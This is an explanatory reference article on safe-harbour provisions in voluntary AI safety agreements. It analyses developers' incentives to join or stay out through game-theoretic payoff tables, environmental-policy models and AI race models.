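# Safe harbours for participants in voluntary safety agreements

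## What a safe harbour in a safety agreement is

A safe harbour is a rule that removes or reduces a legal risk for those who meet stated conditions. The phrase comes from shipping. Davies (2020), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, found that American federal judges used it only for literal refuges for boats until the 1950s, when it became a metaphor for conduct that carries no legal penalty. In a voluntary safety agreement among developers of artificial intelligence (AI), a safe harbour would protect member firms from a penalty, lawsuit or burden that other firms still face. It is meant to give developers a reason to join, since many would otherwise do better by staying out.

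### Why developers stay out

In February 2025, around the AI Action Summit in Paris, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their AI systems. Peter Wildeford welcomed these frameworks in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay he wrote from the summit, but he also described their weakness. If every company keeps to strong safety practices, all of them gain from lower risk and steadier public trust. But a company that cuts corners while the others keep to those practices moves faster, spends less and may take their customers. Little prevents this, because a company can drop a voluntary commitment when it likes and faces few consequences for doing so. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and withdrew the promise in 2025, citing competition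 as one reason.

In an invented example of the trap, five developers each decide whether to test a new model for three more months before releasing it. The testing costs a developer $30 million. Each developer that tests also makes an accident that would hurt the whole industry less likely, which is worth $10 million to each of the five, including the one that tested. A developer that skips the testing takes $5 million in sales from every rival that tests.

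| One developer's choice | Its result if the other four test | Its result if the other four skip |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 20 | −40 |
| Skip | 60 | 0 |

A firm gets 40 more by skipping in either column. So all five skip, and each ends with 0 instead of the 20 it could have had. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can do better by changing only its own. Such an equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as this one is, and goodwill alone does not get a firm out of it.

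A voluntary collective safety agreement is a set of safety measures that several developers promise one another, or a government, to carry out, although no law obliges them to sign. Joining may still bring rewards or penalties, as the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) noted of agreements on greenhouse gases. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies made such promises about generative AI and intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Google's weapons pledge was not collective, because the company made it alone. Much of the theory comes from environmental policy, where officials, trade associations and firms invented such schemes before anyone had analysed them systematically, according to the OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*.

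A participant is a developer that has joined the agreement, whether or not it keeps to it. A holdout is a developer that could join but has not. A breach is a participant's failure to do what it agreed to do, such as quietly skipping the testing, so a holdout cannot commit one. Somebody has to detect breaches and respond to them. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, complained that the theoretical literature had neglected the "obvious point" that even voluntary policies need enforcement.

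Free riding is enjoying what an agreement achieves without bearing its cost, as the developer that collects 60 in the table does. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied the case in which a government threatens a whole industry with costly rules unless the industry meets an environmental goal by itself. If the other firms meet the goal, a holdout also avoids the rules, at no expense. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, point to agreements that mainly spread cheap methods of cutting pollution. Firms outside these agreements can benefit by copying the methods.

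The last term is exposure, the expected cost of the penalties, lawsuits, scrutiny or lost access that a firm faces without protection. A one-in-ten chance of losing 500 is an exposure of 50.

### The four parts of a safe harbour

Black's Law Dictionary, which Davies quotes, defines a safe harbour as a provision "that affords protection from liability or penalty". This definition is correct but leaves most of the design open: whom the safe harbour protects, from what, on what conditions, and how they lose the protection.

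The American rule on children's online privacy answers all of these. eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*, the section of the federal regulations that governs the arrangement, allows an industry group to write its own privacy guidelines and ask the Federal Trade Commission to approve them. The Commission then deems website operators that follow the approved guidelines compliant with the rule's main duties. In return, the guidelines must give children substantially the same protection as the rule or more, and the group must review every operator's practices at least once a year. An operator that departs from the guidelines can no longer count on being deemed compliant. The group must also have some way to discipline it, for example by publicly reporting the action taken against it or by referring repeat offenders to the Commission. The Commission can also revoke its approval of the guidelines, which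 ends the safe harbour for every operator under them, including those that followed them.

A US bill on AI has the same structure, though it involves no agreement among firms. The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would shield AI developers from civil liability for their products' errors when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use those products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer must publish a technical description of the product and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and must tell professionals about its known limits and failures. The protection never covers reckless or wilful misconduct. A developer also loses immunity for harm that results from its failure to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill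 in June 2025, and the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, listed no further step as of April 2026.

A firm does not break the law by being outside a safe harbour. The legal scholar Susan Morse stresses this in the University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025), explaining that the firm just has to show in some other way that its conduct was lawful. This keeps joining a safety agreement voluntary, because a firm that declines to join faces the ordinary law and its usual risks.

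### What it can protect from

Fines are the simplest liability for a safe harbour to remove. Morse gives the example of E-Verify, a federal database that American employers can use to check whether a new employee may legally work. An employer that used it when hiring pays no penalty if the employee later turns out to have been ineligible.

The RISE Act addresses tort liability, the duty to compensate people for harm. Protection from this liability comes in degrees, as the history of California's Senate Bill 813 shows. The law firm Pillsbury described an earlier draft that would have given developers with an approved safety certificate an affirmative defence against certain civil claims, meaning a ground for defeating a claim even if the facts alleged are true. The text that the governor signed in September 2026, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* page reproduces, provides only that an audit under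 the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can use the audit as evidence, which is probably worth something, but can still lose the case.

A safe harbour can also offer relief from closer supervision. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that their special education policies would not raise an audit flag if at most 8.5% of their students were in special education. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, according to the University of Texas School of Law article, and the agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand. Other factors may have contributed to the fall, but the case suggests that the prospect of avoiding an audit can change conduct substantially, and that a badly chosen condition will change it for the worse.

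Losing market access may be the most serious risk for an AI developer. CNA's October 2026 report *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how the Trump administration barred the developer Anthropic from the Pentagon that February, and how the US government forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Neither measure came with a safe harbour, but they show that a government can take a product off the market, so protection from such an order would be worth having.

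### Relief from an exposure and permission to cooperate

People use "safe harbour" for two legal devices that have very different effects on firms that refuse to join an agreement. The first relieves participants of a legal risk that every firm would otherwise face. The children's privacy programmes do this, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers its signatories something similar. The second permits firms to make an agreement that the law might otherwise punish.

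Davies gives a clear case of permission from American labour law. In 1959 Congress banned "hot cargo" agreements, in which an employer promises a union not to do business with some other employer, but it exempted the garment industry, where unions needed such agreements to fight sweatshops. The exemption lets the two sides sign but does not free them from other duties. A federal appeals court held in 2003 that a garment union could still be liable for failing to represent its own members fairly. The equivalent for AI developers would be an exemption from competition law for an agreement to slow down, or a safe harbour for companies that share safety information. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a report by the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, mentioned the latter as an option.

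If the five developers agree to delay their releases, competition authorities might treat the agreement as a cartel. An exemption lets the five sign without that fear. But a developer that doesn't sign faces no cartel fine, so it loses nothing by going without the exemption, and it can keep selling while the others wait. A safe harbour leaves holdouts worse off than participants only if it protects participants from a legal risk that both groups would otherwise face. The competition exemption may still be indispensable, since few firms will sign an illegal agreement, but it doesn't give them a reason to join.

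A subsidy does give firms a reason to take part, but the public treasury pays for it. When a safe harbour lifts tort liability, part of the cost may fall on injured people who can no longer sue. This helps explain why some commenters to the NTIA doubted that AI companies should have a safe harbour for harms their systems cause. An amnesty forgives what a firm has already done, whereas a safe harbour depends on meeting conditions that apply to the conduct it covers. The RISE Act, for instance, covers only acts and omissions from December 2025 onwards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safe harbour that AI developers would grant rather than receive. It would protect outside researchers who test the developers' systems in good faith and now risk suspended accounts or legal action.

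### When a firm joins

A firm joins when the exposure it escapes by joining exceeds the cost of compliance plus the advantage it gives up by not staying out. In symbols:

E_out − E_in > C + A

E_out is the firm's exposure if it stays out of the agreement, and E_in is its exposure if it joins. C is the cost of the measures the agreement requires. A is the competitive gain from staying out, minus the benefit the firm would have received from its own precautions making the industry safer. The firm estimates all four based on what it expects the other firms to do.

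In the example C is 30. Staying out gains a firm 20 in sales but loses it the 10 that its own testing would have returned, so A is 10 and the right side comes to 40. Now add a law under which every developer runs a 10% risk of losing 500 in court, an exposure of 50. A safe harbour that cuts the risk to 1% for participants reduces their exposure to 5. They escape 45, which is more than 40, so each developer does better by joining, whatever the others do. All five joining is now the Nash equilibrium, and each ends with 15. The protection need not be complete, but if it cut the risk only to 3%, participants would escape just 35 and all five would stay out.

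The same formula applies to permission to cooperate. Without permission, E_in includes a possible fine for making the agreement, which E_out does not. Permission removes that fine, which at best lowers E_in to E_out. The left side is then zero, and the right side is still 40.

The inequality describes when a firm will sign, and some firms have little to lose by signing. A firm that already tests for three months has almost no extra cost of compliance, so it will join for very little protection, but its joining adds no safety. A firm that expects to breach without losing its protection will also join readily, because it escapes the exposure without incurring C.

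The left side depends entirely on there being an exposure to escape, which is uncertain in the United States. Congress had passed no federal AI law by October 2026, as CNA reported, and policy rested mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. New legislation could raise E_out. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covered a House Democrat's draft bill the same month that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. Existing negligence law may also raise E_out. Wildeford points out that courts often judge a company's care by what similar companies do, so once most developers test for three months, a developer that doesn't will find its conduct harder to defend.

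## Protecting the whole industry or only those who join

How much a firm reduces its exposure to a penalty by joining depends on whom the safe harbour covers. Under industry-wide protection, every firm escapes the penalty once the group meets its target, whereas under participants-only protection a firm must join to escape it. *Collective Environmental Agreements* (Millock and Salanié, 2000) describes the first kind of protection as a public good, which benefits even firms that don't join, and the second as a club good, which benefits only members.

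### A tax on both firms or on neither

Dawson and Segerson worked out what firms do under industry-wide protection, using an example with two identical firms. A firm that emits e units of pollution earns a profit of 100 − (10 − e)² dollars. Its profit is highest, at $100, when it emits 10 units, and each further cut reduces profit by more than the one before. Cutting two units reduces profit by $4, and cutting four reduces it by $16. Without regulation, the two firms emit 20 units between them. A regulator wants no more than 16 and lets them try to meet that target voluntarily. If they miss it, the regulator will tax both firms $4 for every unit they emit.

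Under the tax, each firm would cut its emissions to 8 units, the point beyond which further cuts would cost more than the tax they saved. Its profit would be 96 before tax and 64 after paying 32 in tax. If both firms join the agreement instead, they share the cut equally, so each emits 8 units and keeps the whole 96. If only one joins, the other still emits 10 units, so the joiner must cut to 6, which leaves it with a profit of 84. In each cell below, firm 1's profit comes first.

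| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If firm 2 joins, firm 1 earns 96 by joining and 100 by staying out, so it stays out. If firm 2 stays out, firm 1 earns 84 by joining and 64 by staying out, so it joins. The deeper cut, from 8 units to 6, costs it 12, but it avoids 32 in tax. Exactly one firm therefore joins, and nothing in the example determines which. A difference in costs wouldn't necessarily determine it either, since Dawson and Segerson give another example in which one firm can cut pollution more cheaply but either can end up as the only participant.

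The two firms still meet the target, since 6 and 10 make 16, but at a higher cost than necessary. One firm cutting four units loses 16 in profit, whereas two firms cutting two units each would lose only 8 between them. Total profit before tax is therefore 184 under the agreement and 192 under the tax. Both firms still prefer the agreement, because they would pay 64 between them under the tax. The extra 8 spent on cutting pollution is a loss to society, whereas the tax would only transfer money to the government.

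The holdout's choice follows from the previous section's condition for joining. Once its rival has joined, a firm that stays out has no remaining exposure, but joining would still cost it 4.

### Partial participation in a larger industry

For an industry of any size, Dawson and Segerson look for a self-enforcing agreement, one that lasts even though firms are free to leave. Each participant must be at least as well off as under the tax, and no firm can gain by leaving or joining on its own.

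When the firms are identical, only one number of participants satisfies all of these conditions and meets the target, namely the smallest number that can meet it and still do at least as well as under the tax. If more firms than that have joined, one of them can leave and earn the higher profit of a holdout, because the rest will carry on without it. If only the smallest number have joined and one leaves, the others will find the agreement unprofitable and abandon it, and the tax will then fall on every firm, including the one that left.

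In this reference's own calculation, only two of five firms join when all five have the same profit function and face a combined target of 40 units and the same $4 tax. A single participant would have to cut all 10 units and would earn nothing, compared with 64 under the tax. Two participants would cut 5 units each and earn 75 each, while the three firms that stay out would earn 100 each. The cut would cost 50 in total, compared with 20 under the tax. With this profit function and a target of 8 units per firm, roughly a third of a large industry would join.

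The agreement can also fail to start. If the regulator in the two-firm example wants 12 units instead of 16, it needs a tax of $8, which would leave each firm with 36. A lone participant would have to cut its emissions to 2 units and would also earn 36, so it gains nothing by joining. Both firms staying out is then an equilibrium, as is either firm joining alone. Dawson and Segerson think firms might settle on meeting the target, since no firm loses by it and some gain, but nothing in their model compels this.

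An even stricter target can lead every firm to join. With a target of 10 units, a lone participant would have to stop polluting altogether and would earn nothing. Each firm therefore knows that if it left, the other would leave too, and each would earn only 25 under the tax. Both stay in and earn 75. A minimum participation rule has the same effect by contract, because the agreement binds nobody until enough firms have joined. Under industry-wide protection, then, whether a firm joins depends on whether it thinks the others would keep the agreement going without it. This fits Brau and Carraro's finding that no agreement forms when its benefits are a pure public good, unless the regulator sets a target for the industry.

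In the model, the pollution target is met despite the free riders because pollution adds up, so a participant can make up for a holdout by cutting more. An AI developer that tests its own model twice as long does little about the danger from a rival's untested one. In the earlier example of five developers, suppose the law protects all five once any three of them test. A developer whose testing is needed to reach three would gain 40 by skipping it but lose protection worth 45, so it tests. The other two skip the testing and keep their protection, and two untested models go on sale. The main drawback of industry-wide protection for pollution was wasted money, but for AI it also leaves some of the danger in place.

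### A tax only on the firm that stays out

Dawson and Segerson do not analyse a tax that falls only on non-participants, although they note that some real programmes work this way. This reference's own calculation covers that case with one change to the two-firm example. The regulator now taxes any firm that stays out, whatever the other firm does, and a firm that joins has to cut only to 8 units.

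| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | 96, 96 | 96, 64 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 64, 96 | 64, 64 |

A firm gets 96 if it joins and 64 if it stays out, whatever the other firm does, so both join. Together they emit 16 units, and the cut costs 8 rather than 16. Neither firm has to guess how many others will join or whether the agreement would survive if it stayed out.

Joining beats staying out by a wide margin in this example. A holdout pays 32 in tax and loses 4 from the cut it makes to reduce the tax, so it is 36 worse off than if it made no cut and paid no tax. A participant loses only the 4. Firms would still join if staying out also won them some business from participants, as long as that business brought in less than 32. Unlike AI developers, though, these two firms don't compete for customers.

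Participants-only protection is also harder to run. Dawson and Segerson point out that a regulator with an industry-wide target has to measure only total pollution, perhaps by sampling the air or water. To tax only the holdouts, it must know what each one emits. It must also check the participants, because a firm that signs, goes on emitting 10 units and keeps its protection earns 100, more than an honest participant. Millock and Salanié distinguish free riding by outsiders from free riding by signatories, and taxing outsiders solves only the first problem.

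### Whether firms believe the threat

So far the tax has been certain, but in practice a government may change its mind, lose an election or fail to pass the law. Suppose the regulator taxes a holdout with probability q, and the holdout can wait to see whether the tax comes before it adjusts its emissions. The holdout earns 64 if it is taxed and 100 if it is not, for an average of 100 − 36q. A firm that joins still earns 96, so a firm joins only if q is greater than 1/9, or about 11%.

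That threshold is low only because joining costs little in this example. It equals the cost of joining, 4, divided by the loss from the penalty, 36. If staying out also won a firm 30 in sales, joining would cost it 34, and the probability would have to exceed 34/36, or about 94%.

Protecting the whole industry requires a more credible threat. A firm whose rival has stayed out earns 84 by meeting the target alone, so it does this only if q exceeds 4/9. When q is between 1/9 and 4/9, both firms join, but only if each is sure that the other would abandon the agreement if left alone. Once q passes 4/9, only one firm joins, because the other can rely on it to meet the target alone. A more credible threat can therefore reduce participation, even though the tax hasn't changed.

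Millock and Salanié noticed this oddity in an earlier model by Segerson and Dawson and thought it didn't match observed practice. They traced it to the assumption that firms notice a defection in time to make up for it before the regulator checks. In their own model, firms can't make up for it in time. A firm that breaks the agreement earns higher profits for one period, but the group misses its target and the tax then applies permanently. Firms therefore comply only if they care enough about later profits. With the numbers above, a firm earns 100 now and 64 in every later period if it breaks the agreement, or 96 in every period if it complies, so it complies if it values a dollar next period at more than 11 cents today.

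A threat is weaker still when it is both uncertain and delayed. A firm that sees a 30% chance of a tax next period, and values next period's money at a third of today's, treats the threat as worth 10% of an immediate and certain one. That is just below the 1/9 threshold, so the firm stays out. Millock and Salanié calculate that an industry could sustain a 20% cut over ten years if its firms discount the future by less than about 15% a year. An AI developer that expects market leadership to be settled in the next year or two probably discounts much more steeply, so a penalty several years away would have little effect on its decision.

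Uncertainty about the size of the penalty also weakens it. Millock and Salanié show that an agreement is harder to sustain when firms don't know how strict the later tax will be, even if its average is the same. This is because firms adapt to whatever tax is imposed. In the example, a firm is left with 64 if the tax is sure to be $4. If the tax is equally likely to be zero or $8, the firm is left with either 100 or 36, which averages 68.

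Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator that bargains with a polluter under the threat of legislation that may or may not pass. With one firm, there is always some agreement that benefits both sides, and a higher probability of legislation generally leads to a deeper cut in pollution. If the probability is high enough, the agreement can reach the best level for society, though Segerson and Miceli stress that this isn't guaranteed. With several firms, free riding can make any agreement less likely. Segerson (1998), in *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, reports that their 1998 paper also found that an agreement may protect the environment more or less than regulation would. The outcome depends on the threat, the two sides' bargaining power and what it costs society to raise money for any subsidy.

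Segerson and Miceli take the probability of legislation as given, but firms can work to change it. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models a polluter who offers campaign contributions to a legislator, who weighs them against the public's welfare and passes a weaker law than the best one. The weaker law makes the agreement look better by comparison, but it is also the only punishment for breaking the agreement, so a firm has less to fear from a breach. A firm that gives little weight to later costs may even sign without intending to comply, just to delay the law.

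Glachant finds that an agreement of this kind never reaches the best outcome for society, though it sometimes does better than the law. Where legislators mostly resist lobbying, the agreement does better if the firm is patient, because the firm would face a strict law later. Where legislators yield easily, the agreement does better if the firm is impatient. An AI developer can support a voluntary agreement in public while lobbying against the law that gives the agreement its force. If the lobbying succeeds, there is very little for the safe harbour to protect participants from.

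### Why not regulate everyone

A regulator that can punish holdouts could presumably impose the same rules on every firm without an agreement. In the two-firm example, when the tax falls only on holdouts, a holdout cuts its emissions to 8 units anyway to save tax, so the firms emit 16 units in total whether both join, one joins or neither does. Joining saves a firm 32 in tax but doesn't reduce total emissions. Dawson and Segerson acknowledge that in their own model the regulator would never prefer the agreement to the tax. Segerson also found no case for a subsidised voluntary programme if the regulator can run the cheapest mandatory policy at no extra cost.

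Regulators seldom can, so the objection is weaker outside the model. A mandatory rule may dictate one method to firms that know better ones. Dawson and Segerson report that when the threatened regulation is inflexible in this way, an agreement meets the same standard at a lower total cost even if some firms free ride. Suppose the rule would bring both firms down to 8 units by making each install equipment that costs 20, for a total of 40. The lopsided agreement, in which one firm makes the whole cut by its own methods, costs 16. The inflexible rule is then useful as a threat, but Segerson notes that firms won't believe it unless the regulator is prepared to carry it out.

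Hansen (1997) could not rule out voluntary agreements that raise the cost of compliance and leave society worse off. So a regulator needs some reason to think that firms have better methods than the rule allows. The firms' enthusiasm for an agreement isn't enough, since they would also welcome one that only spared them a tax.

Another answer to the objection is that a voluntary approach can spare the regulator from having to gather information. When rain washes chemicals off many farms into the same lake, a regulator can measure the pollution in the lake but not how much came from each farm. To set the right tax, it would have to study every farm's land and costs. *Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006) models a regulator that announces a standard for the lake and promises to do the study and impose the tax only if the farmers miss it. The farmers already know their own land,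 and in one equilibrium of the model they make the cheapest combination of cuts, so the regulator never has to pay for the study.

This protection covers the whole industry, so some farmers may still leave the work to others. Segerson and Wu find that when farms differ, a tax on future pollution alone cannot both remove that temptation and cut pollution at the lowest cost. A tax that also covers the earlier period in which the farmers missed the standard can do both, and it makes the lowest-cost cuts the only equilibrium. But the scheme works only if farmers believe that the regulator would pay for the study. A more expensive study increases what the agreement saves but makes the threat less believable.

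Protecting only participants can also make firms reveal what they know about themselves. *Certification as a Rationale for Voluntary Agreements*, a working paper by González (2011), describes a regulator that cannot tell clean firms from dirty ones and cannot yet tax them, but will be able to tax them later. In its numerical example, the damage firms do per unit of output is spread evenly between 0 and 4. Without further information, the regulator would charge every firm for the average, 2, so clean firms would pay for more damage than they do. The agreement lets a firm prove its own damage through an audit and pay only for that.

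If audits are free, every firm that does less than 2 in damage takes one. The remaining firms do an average damage of 3, so the regulator raises their tax to 3. Firms between 2 and 3 then want an audit too, the tax on the rest rises to 3.5, and so on until every firm has revealed how much damage it does. The regulator can then set a tax that fits each firm, which it could not have done by regulating everyone at the start. González shows that this depends on two conditions. The regulator must eventually have the power to tax, since otherwise no firm would pay to escape the tax, and the audit must distinguish clean firms from dirty ones. An AI regulator that cannot yet tell careful developers from careless ones might learn from an agreement in the same way, but current safety audits may not be able to distinguish them either.

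Costly audits stop the process partway and can make the agreement harmful. With an audit cost of 1 per unit of output, González's formulas imply that about a quarter of the firms certify and the tax on the others rises to about 2.5. Total welfare over the two periods falls from 8 to about 6.6 (again this reference's own calculation). A firm chooses to be audited if the audit costs less than the tax it would save. Society gains only from the better-fitted tax, and that gain may be smaller than the cost of the audit. The regulator in the model cannot turn such firms away, so it can end up with too many participants.

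## Whether to punish broken pledges, unsafe conduct or refusal to pledge

An AI developer that skips safety work may finish ahead of its rivals and take most of the market, unlike the firms in the pollution models. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) modelled this as a race, and later papers added sanctions. These can apply to all unsafe conduct, to developers that pledge to be safe and then cheat, or to developers that refuse to pledge. A safe harbour for participants only is closest to a sanction for refusing to pledge.

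### A race between two developers

In the basic model, two developers race to complete W steps and win a prize B, such as dominance of a market. In every round, each developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. A safe developer pays a small cost and completes one step per round. An unsafe developer pays nothing and completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first to finish takes the prize, or they share it if they finish together. The two developers also divide a small market income each round, which hardly matters if the prize is large and can be won soon. A developer that skips precautions throughout has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has won.

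Han and colleagues mostly use a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 steps and an unsafe speed of 1.5 steps per round. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, or 150 per round. If it has a 60% chance of losing the prize to a disaster, it averages 60 per round. Two unsafe developers split the prize and average 30 each. The table leaves out the market income and the cost of precautions.

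| One developer's choice | Winnings per round if its rival is safe | Winnings per round if its rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Both developers therefore end with 30 instead of 50, the same trap as in the earlier example of five developers, but here it depends on the chance of disaster. Two safe developers earn B/2W each per round, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p_r)sB/2W. Safety is therefore better for the pair when

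p_r > 1 − 1/s

With s at 1.5, this means a chance of disaster above 0.33.

The model then simulates which conduct spreads among 100 developers that race in pairs. Developers tend to copy others that have won more, and occasionally change their conduct at random, rather than working out their best choice. The probability that developer A copies developer B is 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))), where f is a developer's average winnings and β is how strongly developers respond to a difference in winnings. With β at 0.1, a developer has about a 73% chance of copying one whose average winnings are 10 higher.

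In a large population, the conduct more likely to take over is the one with the higher total winnings from one race against a safe rival and one against an unsafe rival. Safe conduct earns B/2W in the first race and practically nothing in the second. Unsafe conduct earns (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sB/2W) from the two. Safe conduct therefore spreads when

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

which is 0.78 when s is 1.5. The two boundaries divide the possible races into three zones.

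| Chance of disaster when s = 1.5 | Conduct that is better for the pair | Conduct that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |

Private and collective interests conflict only in the middle zone, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. Near the top of this zone, developers act unsafely more from fear of losing to an unsafe rival than from hope of beating a safe one. At a 70% chance of disaster, an unsafe developer earns 45 against a safe rival, less than the 50 it would get by being safe. But a safe developer that meets an unsafe rival gets nothing, so unsafe conduct still spreads. The threat of retaliation doesn't help in a short race, because a developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move has already fallen behind after one round.

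The dilemma zone grows as the number of developers increases, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins. With five developers, the zone's upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, while its lower boundary stays at 0.33.

The low-risk zone rests on generous assumptions. The model treats a 30% chance of disaster as acceptable, partly because a developer that causes a disaster loses only its own winnings. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster hurts the rival developer, which made little difference in a short race, but that version still leaves out harm to the public. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth nine times the prize, the lower boundary would fall from 33% to about 3% (this reference's own calculation). The model also counts winnings per round, so finishing sooner is a gain in itself. If it counted winnings per race, two unsafe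 developers would never do better than two safe ones, and there would be no low-risk zone. The warnings of over-regulation in these papers rely on this fairly lenient standard.

### Punishing all unsafe conduct

Punishing anyone who skips precautions is the obvious response to the dilemma zone, but the punishment has to affect who wins the race. A modest fine would do little. In the 2019 model, a developer caught being unsafe can lose its market income for that round, or even for many rounds, but in a short race neither boundary of the zone moves because the prize is so much larger than the lost income.

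Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, therefore added safe developers that give up some of their own speed to slow down an unsafe rival. In practice they might report the rival to the authorities or refuse to work with it. Suppose a safe developer gives up 0.3 of its speed to reduce an unsafe rival's by 1. The rival's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher wins. Such punishment makes unsafe conduct less common in the dilemma zone. It can help even when the punisher loses as much speed as the rival. If it is severe enough to stop both developers, punishers tend to displace unsafe developers throughout the dilemma zone.

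Unfortunately, punishment that harms its target a lot and the punisher little works just as well in the low-risk zone, where taking risks is the better choice in the model. The punisher still overtakes its unsafe rival, and safe conduct spreads although both developers would earn more by going faster. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the dilemma zone, but it would have to know the chance of disaster and how much speed developers gain by skipping precautions. With a new technology, it may not learn either until the technology is widely used and hard to control.

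Rewards avoid the problem because they do not reduce risk-taking in the low-risk zone. In the same paper, some safe developers reward others by helping them go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. In the dilemma zone, however, punishment generally works at least as well. Rewards do better only when the giver loses a lot of speed and the recipient gains much more, as when one developer gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to another's. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows the risk, and strong sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

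### Punishing only participants that cheat

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers that break a mutual pledge. Before the race, each of two developers decides whether to pledge to take precautions in every round, and the agreement binds them only if both pledge. A developer that then skips precautions loses speed as a penalty, while one that refused to pledge can skip them without punishment.

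| Strategy | Pledges? | Conduct if both have pledged | Conduct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest participant | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Punishing participant | Yes | Safe, and slows down a cheat | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Safe holdout | No | No agreement forms | Safe |
| Unsafe holdout | No | No agreement forms | Unsafe |

Honest participants keep their word but leave the cost of punishing to others, so they free ride on the punishing participants.

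In the simulations with an unsafe speed of 1.5, unsafe holdouts take over where the risk is low. Punishing participants take over in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe holdouts take over in the rest of that zone and in the high-risk zone. In each zone, the winning strategy mostly produces the conduct that is better for the pair. Some cheats survive when punishers lose as much speed as they take away, so participants need an effective way to punish.

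Han and colleagues compare this with a system nobody can opt out of, which amounts to punishing all unsafe conduct. In that system, punishment that is effective and puts little burden on the punisher suppresses risk-taking in much of the low-risk zone, while punishment that puts a heavy burden on the punisher leaves much of the dilemma zone unsafe. Letting developers stay out improves the result in both cases.

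Exempting developers that refuse to pledge from punishment would make the race safer, because a developer that refuses can no longer count on its rival to take precautions. A participant takes precautions only if its rival has also pledged, which is in effect a minimum participation rule for an industry of two. At a 60% chance of disaster, two developers that keep their pledges earn 50 each, but if either refuses, both race unsafely and earn 30 each. At a 20% chance, they earn 50 each with the agreement and 60 each without it. Each developer therefore wants the agreement only when safety is better for both, and no regulator has to measure the risk.

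With five developers, four might go ahead without the fifth, which would then have no obligations while its rivals acted safely. Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more developers, but left pledges by larger groups to future work. The developers in their model also learn by copying whatever succeeded in many earlier races. A few real developers in a single race can't learn this way and would have to estimate the chance of disaster before deciding whether to pledge.

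An outside institution, rather than the other participants, can punish cheats. The model then has no participants who punish, and its results are similar. Han and colleagues tried sanctions that reduced a cheat's speed by 1 and by 0.5, and the smaller one worked less well in the dilemma zone. The payoffs suggest why (again this reference's own calculation). A reduction of 1 makes the cheat lose, but a reduction of 0.5 only slows it from 1.5 to 1, the same speed as its honest rival. Because the sanction starts only after the first unsafe round, the cheat keeps a small lead and still takes the whole prize. Cheating an honest rival is then advantageous whenever the chance of disaster is below about 50%.

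Both versions assume that somebody notices every breach after a single round, which is a strong assumption when a developer can hide what it has skipped. Researchers have also only begun to test the theory against evidence about behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a two-company race in the laboratory, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended it to more companies.

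### Punishing refusal to pledge

The published pledge model is the reverse of a safe harbour, because signing exposes a developer to a sanction that only participants can suffer. In the earlier condition for joining, E_out is therefore zero, and joining removes no exposure. A developer joins only because its pledge leads its rival to act safely.

None of these race models includes a penalty for refusing to pledge, so the effects of adding one are inferred here from the same payoffs.

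The first case is a fixed charge on every holdout, whatever its conduct. At a 20% chance of disaster, two unsafe holdouts would earn 60 each without the charge, while two honest participants would earn 50 each. Any charge above 10 per round therefore makes both developers pledge and slow down, although they would jointly earn more by taking the risk. Even with no chance of disaster, a charge above 25 would have the same effect. Charging every holdout thus brings back the over-regulation that the voluntary pledge had removed.

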